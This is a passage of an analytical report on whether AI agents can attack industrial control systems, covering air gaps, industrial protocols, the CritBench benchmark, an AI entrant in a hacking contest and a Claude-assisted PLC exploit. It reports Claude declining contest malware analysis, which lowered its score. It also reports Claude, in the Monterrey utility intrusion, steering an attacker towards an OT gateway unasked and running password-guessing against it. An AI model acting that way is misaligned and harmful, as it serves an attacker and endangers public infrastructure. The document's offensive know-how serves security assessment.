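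It is unclear how much these problems would slow an agent. A capable agent can rewrite a script for an older system or, like the intruders in Ukraine, use software that is already there. Old systems also hinder defenders, because many current security products no longer run on them. Old operating systems probably make the crossing easier for an agent that adapts well after a failure and harder for one that relies on standard tools. An IT test in which every machine runs recent software would not distinguish between these two kinds of agent.

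### Segmentation and air gaps

A firewall between the office and the plant blocks most traffic, but it has to permit whatever the business needs. In Ukraine, the permitted route was the VPN, and the intruders had valid logins for it. Segmentation is therefore only as strong as the rules for using the permitted connections. CISA recommended that owners use one-way links where the task allows, keep permanent vendor connections out of the control network, and let operators open remote access only for a limited time. It also advised against relying on "read only" settings in software to restrict access meant only for monitoring.

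These measures seem to help even when they do not stop an intruder. SANS, discussing a 2026 Dragos report, describes the same intrusions as "slower, louder, and easier to manage" at sites with sound network design. This is the judgement of organisations that sell training and security products, not a controlled comparison. The point still matters for AI agents because they have done best on ranges where no staff were watching for noise.

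A plant that claims an air gap may still have a network connection, such as a forgotten modem that a vendor installed for maintenance or a link that someone switches on only for updates. Other plants have no network connection, but staff and contractors bring in patches and project files on USB drives and laptops. Malware can travel on these devices, as Stuxnet reportedly did. The table shows the options each arrangement would leave an agent outside the plant.

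| Separation | What can still cross | What an agent outside could do |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall with remote access | Permitted traffic and logged-in users | Work interactively, given a valid login |
| One-way gateway out of the plant | Readings from the process | Watch, but send nothing in |
| Supposed air gap with a vendor link | Whatever the vendor's link allows | Work interactively through the vendor |
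| Air gap that USB drives cross | Files, when somebody carries them | Send code in, without live control |
| Air gap with no exchange of media | Nothing, unless a person helps | Nothing |

AI itself may be adding new links to control networks. In a 2026 SANS survey on AI threats to industrial systems, 37 per cent of organisations had deployed or were piloting AI for automation, production or process control. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 26 per cent of the deployments in operation could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection. For another 26 per cent, respondents did not know whether theirs could, so they can hardly be sure of having an air gap.

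### How common the openings are

In the same survey, 44 per cent of respondents named devices reachable from the internet as an initial attack vector into industrial networks, up from 33 per cent in 2025. The share naming removable media, which included USB drives, engineering laptops and vendors' media, rose from 15 to 24 per cent. If these figures are roughly right, many attackers either bypass the office network or reach the plant by a route that no firewall rule covers.

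The percentages give each respondent equal weight, whether their company had one minor incident or twenty. Respondents may also not know how an intruder got in, since Dragos estimates, according to Help Net Security, that fewer than 10 per cent of the world's OT networks are monitored. Staff who read about exposed devices all year may also be more likely to name them in their answers.

How likely chance is to produce a change of at least 11 points also depends on the number of respondents. SANS's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), a separate survey, had 330. If 330 people had answered the question in each of the two years, chance would produce a change that large less than 1 per cent of the time. If only 70 had answered each year, perhaps because the question went only to those with an incident to report, it would do so about 18 per cent of the time. The figures for removable media give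 almost the same results. These calculations assume random samples, which surveys of this kind rarely have.

Security Magazine's *OT/ICS cybersecurity threats remain high* (2022) covers an earlier SANS survey in which 37 per cent of those with a breach named removable media. The questions and respondents differed, so 37, 15 and 24 per cent do not form a trend, but the latest rise looks less dramatic beside the older figure. SANS thanked a sponsor for the 2026 survey and scheduled a marketing director from OPSWAT to present the findings with the survey's author. OPSWAT has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells products that check removable media for malware.

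The survey is reasonable evidence that exposed devices and carried media are common concerns at industrial sites, but it can't be used to estimate the share of plants an AI agent could enter. Remote access looks like a persistent problem across surveys. SANS found that half the incidents reported in 2025 began with unauthorised access from outside, and that fewer than 15 per cent of organisations had controls designed for industrial systems, such as session recording.

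### An agent cut off from its model

Most capable models run in data centres, so an agent that uses one needs a working connection for every step. The attacker's own computer can call the model and send its commands through the same remote access a human intruder would use, so blocking the plant's machines from contacting AI services does not stop this kind of attack. If the control network is truly air-gapped, the commands cannot reach it and the agent cannot continue.

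Some malware also depends on an outside connection. VentureBeat describes LAMEHUG, which calls a remotely hosted model while it runs on the victim's machine. Without that connection, those calls would fail.

Without a live connection, the agent could still write a program outside the plant, and a contractor's USB drive could carry it in. Stuxnet is a precedent, since it had to work without live contact with its makers. But such a program can respond only to situations its maker foresaw. The agent would lose the chance to try something, read the error and try again, which is what makes it effective in IT tests. It would also need detailed knowledge of the specific plant in advance, so much of the difficulty would move into the preparation that Assante and Lee placed in Stage 2.

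A drive or laptop that regularly goes in and out of the control network could restore feedback, but very slowly. An agent that needs 50 exchanges to find its way through a network would take a little over eight minutes at ten seconds per exchange, but nearly a year if a contractor's laptop carried the messages on weekly visits.

An attacker could instead put a model inside the plant. Anyone can download the parameters of some capable models, including Kimi K3. The main obstacle is size. At four bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary workstation's memory. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and would fit on many recent machines, but it would be much less capable. It would not fit on a computer running the usual 32-bit version of Windows XP, which can use at most about 4 gigabytes of memory for everything.

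An insider could bring in a more powerful computer, but someone with that access may not need an AI agent to cause damage. For now, a true air gap probably hinders an agent more than it hinders a skilled human team, though this could change as small models improve. No public test seems to have measured how well a local model attacks a control network without outside help, so the claim that air gaps hinder agents and the replies to it both rest on reasoning about how agents work.

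### The intrusion at Monterrey's water utility

The clearest real case of an AI model encountering the boundary between IT and OT comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models in a campaign against Mexican government bodies. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, recovered a large collection of the attacker's material and asked Dragos to examine the part about the utility.

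Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 artifacts, mostly AI-written malicious scripts. Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, including planning the intrusion, writing tools, and revising them when they failed. One of its scripts had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all built on publicly known techniques. OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and wrote structured reports in Spanish. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had used GPT-4.1 to analyse and summarise material from the compromised systems, and that it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*). Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic also banned accounts.

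The attacker gained access to the utility's office network in January and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server running vNode, a product that passes data between industrial equipment and business systems. Although the attacker had not asked it to look for control systems, Claude recognised the server as a gateway towards them, rated it a valuable target because of its link to critical infrastructure, and looked for a way in. The gateway's login page required only a password. Claude read the vendor's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran automated login attempts.

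All the attempts failed. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker made two rounds of attempts, then went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or could see the utility's industrial operations. According to the security company SOCRadar, the data taken from the utility consisted of procurement records and vendors' bids. Such records can reveal what equipment a plant has bought, but nothing indicates that the attacker used them to find out.

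The case supports the weakest of the three claims about transfer, that IT and OT attacks use some of the same skills. Claude surveyed an unfamiliar network, worked out what a server was for, and read its manual, all of which are ordinary parts of an IT intrusion. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* stresses that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of OT and that the AI supplied it. This seems right, but Claude supplied only the knowledge that a particular product connects to industrial equipment, which the vendor's own website would explain. Knowing this doesn't tell an attacker how the utility's pumps behave.

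The case does not show that success on IT tests carries over to OT. Claude failed at a login page, which is an IT obstacle, so the intrusion gives no evidence of what Claude would have done with a controller. The AISI runs on Cooling Tower similarly got stuck on IT steps. A single campaign with one main model also can't show whether models with better IT scores get further towards control systems.

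The evidence about the IT stage is also limited. Dragos's account of Claude's work begins after the attacker was inside the utility's network, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports Gambit's finding that people broke into several of the campaign's victims manually. A person also gave Claude instructions throughout. SC Media notes that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute have dismissed reports that attackers breached them, although those denials don't concern the utility. Dragos says that Claude found the gateway within hours and that a person would normally take considerably longer. The time for a person is an experienced firm's estimate, as there was no human intruder in the same network for comparison.

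Dragos also concluded that current models give attackers no new capabilities specific to OT. It was describing attackers it had observed up to the spring of 2026, so the fact that models have completed AISI's Cooling Tower simulation does not contradict its conclusion.

The greater worry may be the number of attempts. Dragos points out that far more attackers know IT than know OT, and that an AI model can steer the IT attackers towards control systems they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 intruders a year get into the office networks of utilities, that 1 per cent of them look for control systems, and that 5 per cent of those who look get through. That makes one crossing every two years. If AI raised the share who look to 20 per cent without improving anyone's skill, there would be ten crossings a year. Many of those intruders might then do nothing,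 because they came for data or would not know how to operate the equipment, and the intruder in Monterrey gave up after two rounds of guessing.

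## Industrial protocols and engineering software

An agent that gets into a control network still has to communicate with the equipment there, using protocols that office computers rarely use. These protocols are harder to learn than those used on the web, but most of them don't verify who sent a command. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models already read industrial data well, and that they struggled with live devices largely because they lacked suitable tools.

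### What an industrial protocol carries

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that machines exchange. On the web, a browser requests a page by name and the server returns mostly text. If the request is wrong, the server usually returns an error message that at least roughly explains the problem. Encryption hides the exchange from outsiders, a certificate shows that the server is genuine, and the site can require the user to log in.

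Industrial protocols carry measurements and commands. When the SCADA server polls the water tank's PLC, the PLC returns the level as a number. The server also sends new set points as numbers.

Modbus, which dates from 1979, is one of the simplest of these protocols and still very common. A Modbus device keeps its values in numbered slots. The server might read slot 12 and get the number 700, which could mean the tank is 70.0 per cent full, the water is 700 centimetres deep, or something unrelated to water. The message doesn't include the meaning, which the engineers who set up the system keep elsewhere, often in a project file on the engineering workstation. When the server writes a new value, the PLC normally repeats it in its reply, which confirms that the PLC accepted the number but not that the pump did anything.

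DNP3 is common in North American electricity and water utilities. It adds a type, a time and a quality mark to each value, and it lets a device report a change without waiting for a request. Many European grid operators use IEC 60870-5-104 (IEC 104) for similar work. It also relies on numbered addresses, and it uses numeric codes to show why a device sent each message.

IEC 61850 is a family of standards for substations, the sites where a power grid changes voltage and switches lines. Its values have structured names, so software can look up the position of a particular circuit breaker without a separate list of numbers. Engineers describe the whole substation in configuration files written in XML, a text format also common in IT. The standard's MMS messages read or change named values on request, its GOOSE messages report urgent events to many devices at once, and its Sampled Values messages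 carry a continuous stream of current and voltage measurements.

| | Web traffic | Modbus | DNP3 | IEC 61850 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Mostly text | Numbers in numbered slots | Numbers with type, time and quality | Named values in a standard structure |
| Who starts an exchange | The browser | The supervising computer | Either side | Either side |
| Check on the sender | Usual where it matters | None in the ordinary version | Optional | Optional, through a companion standard |

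### Hard to learn but easy to use

An obscure protocol takes an attacker longer to learn, and a language model was probably trained on less text about it than about the web. But if the protocol doesn't authenticate senders, anyone who has learned it and can reach the device can send it commands. At Monterrey's water utility, Claude found out what an industrial gateway was for but could not get past its login page, a barrier that an ordinary Modbus device doesn't have.

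Obscurity is also a weak protection, because once one programmer learns a protocol well enough to write software for it, everyone else can use that software. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined FrostyGoop, malware that sends Modbus commands, and found that its makers had used an open-source Modbus implementation.

In January 2024, attackers used the FrostyGoop malware against heating controllers in Ukraine. The controllers took inaccurate measurements and malfunctioned, and repairs took nearly two days. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heating. FrostyGoop can send commands to any device that uses the internet version of Modbus. Unit 42 counted about 1.1 million such devices exposed to the internet in one month of autumn 2024.

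FrostyGoop's operators still had to supply the details of their target. A protocol's rules are public, but an attacker who knows Modbus perfectly may still not know what slot 12 contains, because the plant's list of slots is not public. Language models can greatly reduce the work of learning the rules, but they can help with the list only if the attacker has stolen the plant's files or can work out what the slots mean by watching their values change.

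Analysts disagree about how much information on industrial control systems is still secret. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, Katell Thielemann of the research firm Gartner worries that anyone determined enough can now learn about control loops by giving an AI model public drawings and process manuals. This is plausible for standard equipment, but less so for a site's own details, such as the tank's float switch.

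Missing authentication is hard to fix. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, who co-proposed the two-stage attack model, told a US House subcommittee that attackers increasingly use functions built into industrial software and protocols. Lee (2024) pointed out in *Securing Operational Technology* that an owner can't simply patch out these functions, because the plant needs them to operate.

An attacker can also use the plant's own software to handle the protocol. Engineering software turns a click into correctly formatted messages to a controller, and an operator interface does the same for everyday commands. In January 2024, a hacktivist group posted a video of itself manipulating water tanks in Texas through a remotely accessible operator interface. To do this, the group needed to understand the screen but not the protocol. According to Lee's testimony, the group appeared to change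 the tanks' level indicators, which turned on the pumps.

More capable attackers also use tools already on the victim's system. The security company Mandiant investigated a later attack on Ukraine by Sandworm, a Russian group, and judged that this approach had probably saved the attackers time and resources. They may have developed the industrial part of the attack in as little as two months. An AI agent's skill with industrial protocols may therefore matter less in a plant where the agent can take over an engineering workstation or an operator's screen.

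### Industroyer's limited success in 2016

Part of Kyiv lost power on 17 December 2016, a year after intruders had opened Ukrainian circuit breakers through operators' screens. The Slovak security company ESET later described malware that it called Industroyer and that Dragos called CrashOverride. According to E-ISAC and SANS, ESET thought it highly probable that the attackers had used this malware in the outage.

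Industroyer could send commands to substation equipment using grid protocols, including IEC 104 and the MMS part of IEC 61850. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) notes that no earlier attack on a grid had used malware to produce the industrial effect semi-autonomously.

Forescout Vedere Labs' *Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER* concluded that Industroyer's IEC 104 code was very probably a modified version of a publicly available implementation, so the protocol work may have been less original than it looked. The obscurity of grid protocols had done little to protect the grid, at least against a well-resourced group.

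The attack achieved much less than its design allowed. The blackout was fairly brief and affected one substation, and *Anatomy of an attack* calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive". The manual attack in 2015 had hit many more substations and, according to SecurityWeek, caused outages of up to six hours.

The attackers also tried, and failed, to disable protective relays, devices that detect dangerous currents and open breakers before the currents damage equipment. In a reassessment, Dragos infers from the malware's design that the power cut was only the first step towards a more ambitious attack on the transmission system while the relays were out of action.

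The step that failed in the Industroyer attack was an attempt to disable the relays through a known software flaw, which is closer to ordinary hacking than to electrical engineering. The attackers never got far enough to show whether they understood the grid well enough for the rest of the plan. Industroyer is therefore good evidence that causing a large physical effect takes more than sending valid grid commands, but weak evidence about which other skill the attackers lacked.

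### CritBench and the digital substation

The most detailed public test of language models on industrial protocols comes from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer (2026), in *CritBench*, first released in April, gave agents 81 tasks in simulated or recorded IEC 61850 substation environments. The tasks were of three kinds:

- In 30 tasks, the agent read configuration files from real hardware. It might have to count a relay's protective functions or compare two versions of a file to find an unauthorised change.
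- Another 30 tasks used recordings of network traffic. The harder ones required the agent to recognise a device in one recording and find its network address in another.
- In 21 tasks, the agent connected to a live software imitation of a substation device. It had to explore the device or change something on it, such as the position of a breaker or the threshold of a protective function.

For the live tasks that required a change, a separate program checked whether the device's internal values had changed, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success. Some complex tasks allowed partial credit.

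The tests covered OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, and two models whose parameters anyone can download, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Overall accuracy over three runs was 86.4 per cent for GPT-5.1, 43.3 per cent for GPT-5 nano, and between 74.9 and 76.6 per cent for the other three.

Keppler and colleagues also built CritLayer, a scaffold with tools for industrial protocols. An agent using it could request a value by name, and the software would compose the message. Agents without CritLayer worked almost entirely through a command line. The table shows each model's score in per cent, first without CritLayer and then with it. The means in the last row are calculated from the five models' scores.

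| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live devices | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 | 82.5 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 | 69.8 → 89.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 | 67.9 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 | 69.9 → 86.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 | 36.3 → 56.5 |
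| Mean | 77.5 → 92.8 | 70.0 → 76.7 | 41.0 → 79.4 | 65.3 → 83.4 |

The paper's text gives overall figures of 58.1 per cent without the scaffold and 77.8 per cent with it, and does not explain why these differ from the figures in the table. The improvement is similar in both, about 20 percentage points in the text and 18 in the table.

Most models did well on configuration files even without special tools. This is the clearest case of an IT skill carrying over, since the files are structured text and an agent can write a short script to search them. The agent also needs some knowledge of the standard, such as which abbreviation stands for an overcurrent relay.

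Keppler and colleagues mainly found that models have learned the standard's terminology but lose track of state when they act on live systems. State here means the device's current condition, which addresses the agent has identified, what it has changed, and what the device requires next. Agents could list the values on a device and still fail to work out which ones they could change. They often tried to write to a value that only reports a condition. In the water tank example, this would be like trying to start the pump by editing the reading that shows whether it is running.

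Agents had particular trouble with IEC 104, which requires messages to be exchanged in a strict order, and they misread the numeric codes in the replies. Some models got into loops when a tool returned unfamiliar data or a command failed without reporting an error. The median MiniMax M2.5 run used about 57,000 tokens, more than three times as many as the median GPT-5.1 run, so persistence alone did not help much.

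### Whether the models lacked skill or tools

The CritLayer scaffold raised GPT-5.1's score on live devices from 60 to 98 per cent without any change to the model, putting it above the model's scores on files and recordings. Across the five models, live tasks were on average slightly easier than traffic recordings when the agents had the scaffold. The weakness that Keppler and colleagues describe therefore mostly affects agents without industrial tools.

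If poor memory had been the main problem, better tools should have helped less, because the agent would still have had to remember what it had done. But a tool that performs an exchange in one step also leaves the agent with less to remember, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations.

CritLayer also supplies OT knowledge, because its tools have the message formats built in. An agent that scores 98 per cent with them may therefore not know the formats itself. This matters to someone defending a substation only if such tools are hard to get. Public software for these protocols already exists, and CritLayer is open source. Writing a missing tool from a public software library and a manual is largely ordinary programming, which language models do well, as Claude's scripts in the Monterrey intrusion showed.

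Newer models would probably show much less of this weakness. GPT-5.1 is several generations older than GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed AISI's hardest corporate range, and in 2026 the consultancy Booz Allen reported agents that used native industrial protocols on real equipment. A newer model may be able to write for itself much of what CritLayer provided. This is a forecast, because CritBench's published scores stop at GPT-5.1. Scores with CritLayer also leave little room for improvement, so a future model that scored 99 per cent would be hard to tell apart from GPT-5.1.

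The results also help show whether IT scores can predict which models are best at OT, because the OT scores vary enough to rank the models, unlike those on Cooling Tower. With CritLayer, GPT-5.1 came first on live devices and the small GPT-5 nano came last, roughly as their general ability would suggest. Without CritLayer, GPT-5 nano beat both Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5. Because the ranking depended on the scaffold, no single IT score could have predicted both orders. However, there were only 21 live tasks, and Keppler and colleagues did not test the same models on a matching set of IT tasks.

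CritBench is also easier than a real substation in several ways. The instructions for live tasks included the device's address and the fact that the agent could read and write values. One set of instructions for traffic analysis explained the standard's abbreviations for status, measurement and control. The live devices ran standard protocol software rather than a manufacturer's firmware (the software built into a device). The breakers were simulated and carried no electricity, and an agent passed by changing a value, regardless of how that change would have affected a grid.

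### An AI agent in an industrial hacking contest

A contest organised by Dragos in October 2025 allows a comparison with people. More than 1,000 teams had 48 hours to solve 34 industrial-themed capture-the-flag challenges. One entrant, CAI, was an agent running mainly on a specialised model called alias1. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) reports that CAI was first between hours 7 and 8, stayed in the top three until hour 21, and finished sixth with 32 challenges solved.

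All seven authors work at Alias Robotics, which makes both CAI and alias1, so they have a commercial interest in a good result. The leaderboard, however, belonged to Dragos. Alias Robotics staff fetched the challenges, submitted the answers, gave CAI minimal hints and sometimes added other models. CAI also used every hint the contest offered. The published scores leave out the penalties for these hints, so they overstate CAI's official points.

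CAI reached 10,000 points in nearly five and a half hours, only about ten minutes before the fastest human team. It was 37 per cent faster than the average of the top five human teams, but one slow team pulled that average down.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues partly blame CAI's fall to sixth place on their decision to stop it after 24 hours. But by then CAI had only two challenges left and had already failed at both. One was not solved by any team, and only the top three teams solved the other, a 1,000-point challenge that would have brought CAI level with them.

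The number of solved challenges that needed industrial knowledge matters more here than CAI's rank. Ten of the 32 challenges it solved were in categories with an industrial label: five on recorded industrial traffic, three on industrial hardware and two on Windows event logs. The two log challenges could well be ordinary IT exercises in an industrial setting, so a reasonable estimate is that eight to ten needed industrial knowledge. The other 22 covered general forensics, reverse engineering, phishing, trivia and an introductory task.

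These labels are a rough guide to which challenges need industrial knowledge. A team might solve an industrial traffic puzzle with ordinary search tools, and a puzzle labelled "forensics" might require knowing what a controller does. The one challenge the paper works through in detail needed no industrial knowledge, because CAI found the flag by searching a program file for readable text.

CAI did about equally well in both groups, solving 10 of the 11 challenges labelled industrial and 22 of the other 23. Without the 7,000 points from the industrial challenges, it would have scored 11,900 and finished outside the top ten, since the tenth-placed team scored 16,500. The result is decent evidence that an agent with some human help can analyse industrial data as well as strong human competitors.

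CAI's capture-the-flag result is not evidence that it could operate a plant. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that capture-the-flag challenges are static puzzles with known solutions. Most of them are closer to CritBench's files and recordings than to its live devices, and models did well on the files and recordings even without industrial tools.

The team also tried Anthropic's Claude Code on some of the challenges, but it refused to analyse malware even when they explained that the task was part of a contest. A model can therefore get a poor OT score because it refuses the work, even if it has the skill to do it.

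### The argument from diversity

CritBench covers one family of substation standards, and success there might mean little at a chemical plant. People have long argued that differences between sites would keep industrial attacks rare. Lee (2023) told a US Senate committee, in *Addressing Cybersecurity Risks to the Critical Parts of the United States' Energy Infrastructure*, that two plants in the same industry once had little in common. Different contractors had built them with different equipment, software, communications and physical processes. An attacker who had learned to disrupt one plant would have had to start almost from scratch at the next.

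Lee argues that this protection has weakened because owners have adopted common software, protocols and designs to save money. His main example is PIPEDREAM, a state-made set of attack tools that Dragos and its partners analysed in 2022. He calls it the first reusable tool that can disrupt or destroy equipment across different industries. *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘* (林, 2026), an article in the Japanese outlet ITmedia, reports that Lee dated the change to about 2021 at a press event in Tokyo in November 2026. Before then, he said, attackers had to build each physically destructive attack individually. Products from companies such as Siemens, Hitachi and Yokogawa have since made infrastructure more alike.

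The trend toward reusable tools seems real, but it had no sharp starting date, since Industroyer was already partly reusable in 2016. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* described it as a framework that could also be used to attack grids in other countries. PIPEDREAM extended reuse from one industry to several, but defenders found it before anyone had used it, so its reliability across many plants is Dragos' assessment rather than an observed result. Dragos, which is Lee's company, sells protection against such attacks.

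More recent incidents support him. In October 2026, intruders tampered with refrigeration controllers in several hundred French supermarkets and raised some temperatures to as high as 50 degrees, according to the ITmedia report. They probably did not need a new attack for each shop, given how many they reached. But shops in the same chain may be much more alike than two refineries are. The security company Waterfall counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. Common equipment has not made such attacks routine, perhaps partly because most criminals gain little from causing physical damage.

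When sites use the same products, an attacker can reuse only part of the work from one site to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes four months of work on protocols and devices and two months on the particular site. Attacking ten sites with no products in common would take 60 months. If all ten used the same products, the attacker could do the first part once and finish in 24 months, with 20 of those spent on the individual sites.

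AI could reduce the remaining site-specific work even if plants stopped becoming more alike. The argument from diversity depends on attacks taking scarce expert time to adapt, and CritBench suggests that a model can read a substation's configuration files quickly and cheaply. If an agent halved the work on each site in the example, the total would fall from 24 months to 14. No test has measured this saving, which would depend on how much of the necessary information is in files an agent can read.

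Sites that share a protocol can respond differently to the same command. Salazar, Castro and colleagues ran Industroyer and a later version against simulated substation networks and devices in *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, and showed that attacks on different targets have different effects. Opening a breaker may black out a district at one substation but not at another, where the current can take a parallel line.

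## Controllers, firmware and the cost of a failed attempt

Valid commands only make a controller do what its designers allowed. An attacker who wants to run new code on the device, or disable a built-in check, usually needs a flaw in its firmware. AI models became very good at finding and exploiting flaws in ordinary software during 2026. In a well-documented attempt to do the same with a real controller, Claude succeeded only with extensive expert help, then accidentally destroyed the device.

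### How a controller differs from a server

Someone looking for a flaw in a popular web server can often download it with its source code and run it on a laptop. If the server crashes, they can look for the cause with a debugger, which pauses a program and shows the contents of its memory, and then restart the server in seconds.

A manufacturer usually distributes a PLC's firmware only as machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor runs. To read it, a researcher needs a decompiler, which reconstructs an approximation of the source code, usually without the original names. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) found that models were not effective at finding flaws in machine code until a decompiler had converted it. Better decompilation also reduced false alarms, at least in the Windows drivers they studied.

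Many PLCs run small, specialised operating systems that few people have written about. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Bruce Schneier and David Lie argue that industrial and older embedded software is unlike most of what models trained on. They expect Claude Mythos Preview to be weakest there unless an expert in the field guides it, but they did not test this. One reader commented that such software is typically so insecure that nobody would need Mythos to break it. Both views may be right, because a flaw can be easy to find but hard to exploit on an unfamiliar device.

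Some controllers are more like ordinary IT systems than others. Some WAGO controllers run Linux, according to a notice in GCVE, a public database of software flaws. Firmware also often contains old copies of open-source software. Bajaj and colleagues had agents do the ordinary IT work of identifying these copies and checking whether they still had flaws already fixed elsewhere.

Debugging is harder to replace. A PLC seldom lets an outsider attach a debugger, so after a failed test a researcher may know only that the device stopped responding. *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (2023) describes earlier researchers who could debug one controller in detail because they had found a backdoor that required physical access. Researchers also have to buy the device, and a bad test can ruin it.

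### Why agents depend on cheap attempts

Anthropic's tests show how much agents gain from software that they can run and restart freely. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment that a computer can discard and recreate. The model could run the program, add debugging code and try again. A tool called AddressSanitizer showed whether suspected memory errors were real. The older Claude Opus 4.6 reported 112 flaws in the Firefox browser, and all of them were real.

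A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000, or less than $20 each on average. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Heelan names two conditions under which using more tokens produces more exploits. The agent needs an environment it can search without human help, and a fast, accurate, automatic check on its solution. He adds that automation may be harder if the agent has to search in the real environment and a wrong action can end the search for good. His example is an intruder being detected and removed from a network, but a controller that permanently stops working also ends the search.

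A controller on a workbench only partly meets Heelan's conditions. An agent can read the firmware any number of times, but one device can handle only one test at a time. A thousand runs that each needed the device for eight and a half hours would take nearly a year. With containers, the same runs could happen in parallel. Buying 20 controllers would cut the year to about 18 days.

The risk of destroying the device can be put in the same terms. Let *s* be the chance that a test succeeds and *d* the chance that it destroys the device, and suppose that both stay the same from test to test. An agent with a single irreplaceable device then has this chance of succeeding before it destroys the device:

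P(success) = s ÷ (s + d)

In an invented example where 2 per cent of tests succeed and 4 per cent destroy the device, the agent has a one in three chance of succeeding before it destroys the device. In a container, where the chance of destroying the target is effectively zero, the agent would succeed eventually. It would also do so with a supply of replacement controllers, after destroying two on average. At $1,000 per controller, that adds an average of $2,000 to the cost of the attack, which matters a lot to a hobbyist but hardly at all to a government.

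An attacker who can buy the same device therefore loses time and money by breaking a copy, but can carry on. In Assante and Lee's two-stage model, serious attackers already do this testing on their own equipment. The single-device formula applies if the attacker can't get a copy, or if the plant's device behaves differently from the copy.

### Running firmware without the device

Researchers have tried for years to avoid needing the hardware by using emulation, in which an ordinary computer imitates the device closely enough to run its firmware. *P2IM* (2019) used this approach to find flaws in several pieces of firmware, including one from a PLC in a food factory's sterilising machine, and confirmed them with working demonstrations. But that PLC was easier to study than most, because it was built on Arduino, a popular hobbyist platform, and the source code of its Modbus software was public.

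Emulating an arbitrary device remains difficult because the emulator has to imitate the chips around the processor as well as the processor, and it needs details such as the memory layout. *SoK* (2026), a large study of emulation for a common family of small ARM processors, lists the lack of these details as a persistent problem when researchers have only the firmware. *FirmCure* (2026) examined more than 100 firmware images and found that emulation failures varied widely and that one often led to another during start-up. Getting past them still relied heavily on human experts.

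Agents may take over some of that work. *FirmCure* proposes an autonomous system for Linux-based firmware, and *FirmPilot* (2026) uses several cooperating agents to recover the environment that a device's firmware needs. Better emulation would give agents a target they can reset, which they now lack, but it would not fully replace the device, because an exploit can depend on details of memory and hardware that the emulator reproduces incorrectly.

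### Claude and the WAGO controller

Forescout, a company that sells security products for industrial and other networks, published its controller experiment on 1 September 2026. Its researchers had a working exploit for one PLC made by WAGO and wanted to know whether Claude could adapt it to a similar WAGO model with different firmware. The flaw was public, and a security advisory had listed the second model as vulnerable.

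Claude received the old exploit, the second model's firmware as machine code, and a connection to a physical controller of that model. It also had a command line and analysis software, including a decompiler, but it had no source code and no debugger on the controller. A researcher worked with Claude throughout.

The researcher started with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and asked it to find the flaw. It found a different bug, which may be a previously unknown vulnerability. In another session, Claude misread the relevant part of the firmware and produced an exploit that did not work, although its saved notes helped in the next session. With more guidance, Claude crashed the controller, which confirmed that the flaw was present but gave no control over the device.

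Gaining control took much longer. Claude tested wrong explanations, decompiled unrelated code and followed false leads, and several sessions ran out of room for text before it had found the problem. The researcher then made three changes:

- Claude Opus 4.6, which could hold about five times as much text at once, replaced Sonnet.
- The instructions now told Claude to ask for help if it was unsure about a detail of the firmware.
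- The researcher showed Claude where in the firmware the flaw was.

Claude and the researcher decompiled further parts of the firmware as Claude needed them. Claude had no debugger, so it wrote a test that checked the controller's uptime after each attempt. The controller kept failing at the same point whatever Claude sent, which helped to identify the obstacle. Once Claude understood the obstacle, it took 12 minutes to produce two working demonstrations, each of which made the controller send a harmless network message.

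The session for this final stage lasted 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. These figures exclude the earlier sessions, the researcher's pay and the price of the controller, although ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* presents them as the time and cost of the whole exploit.

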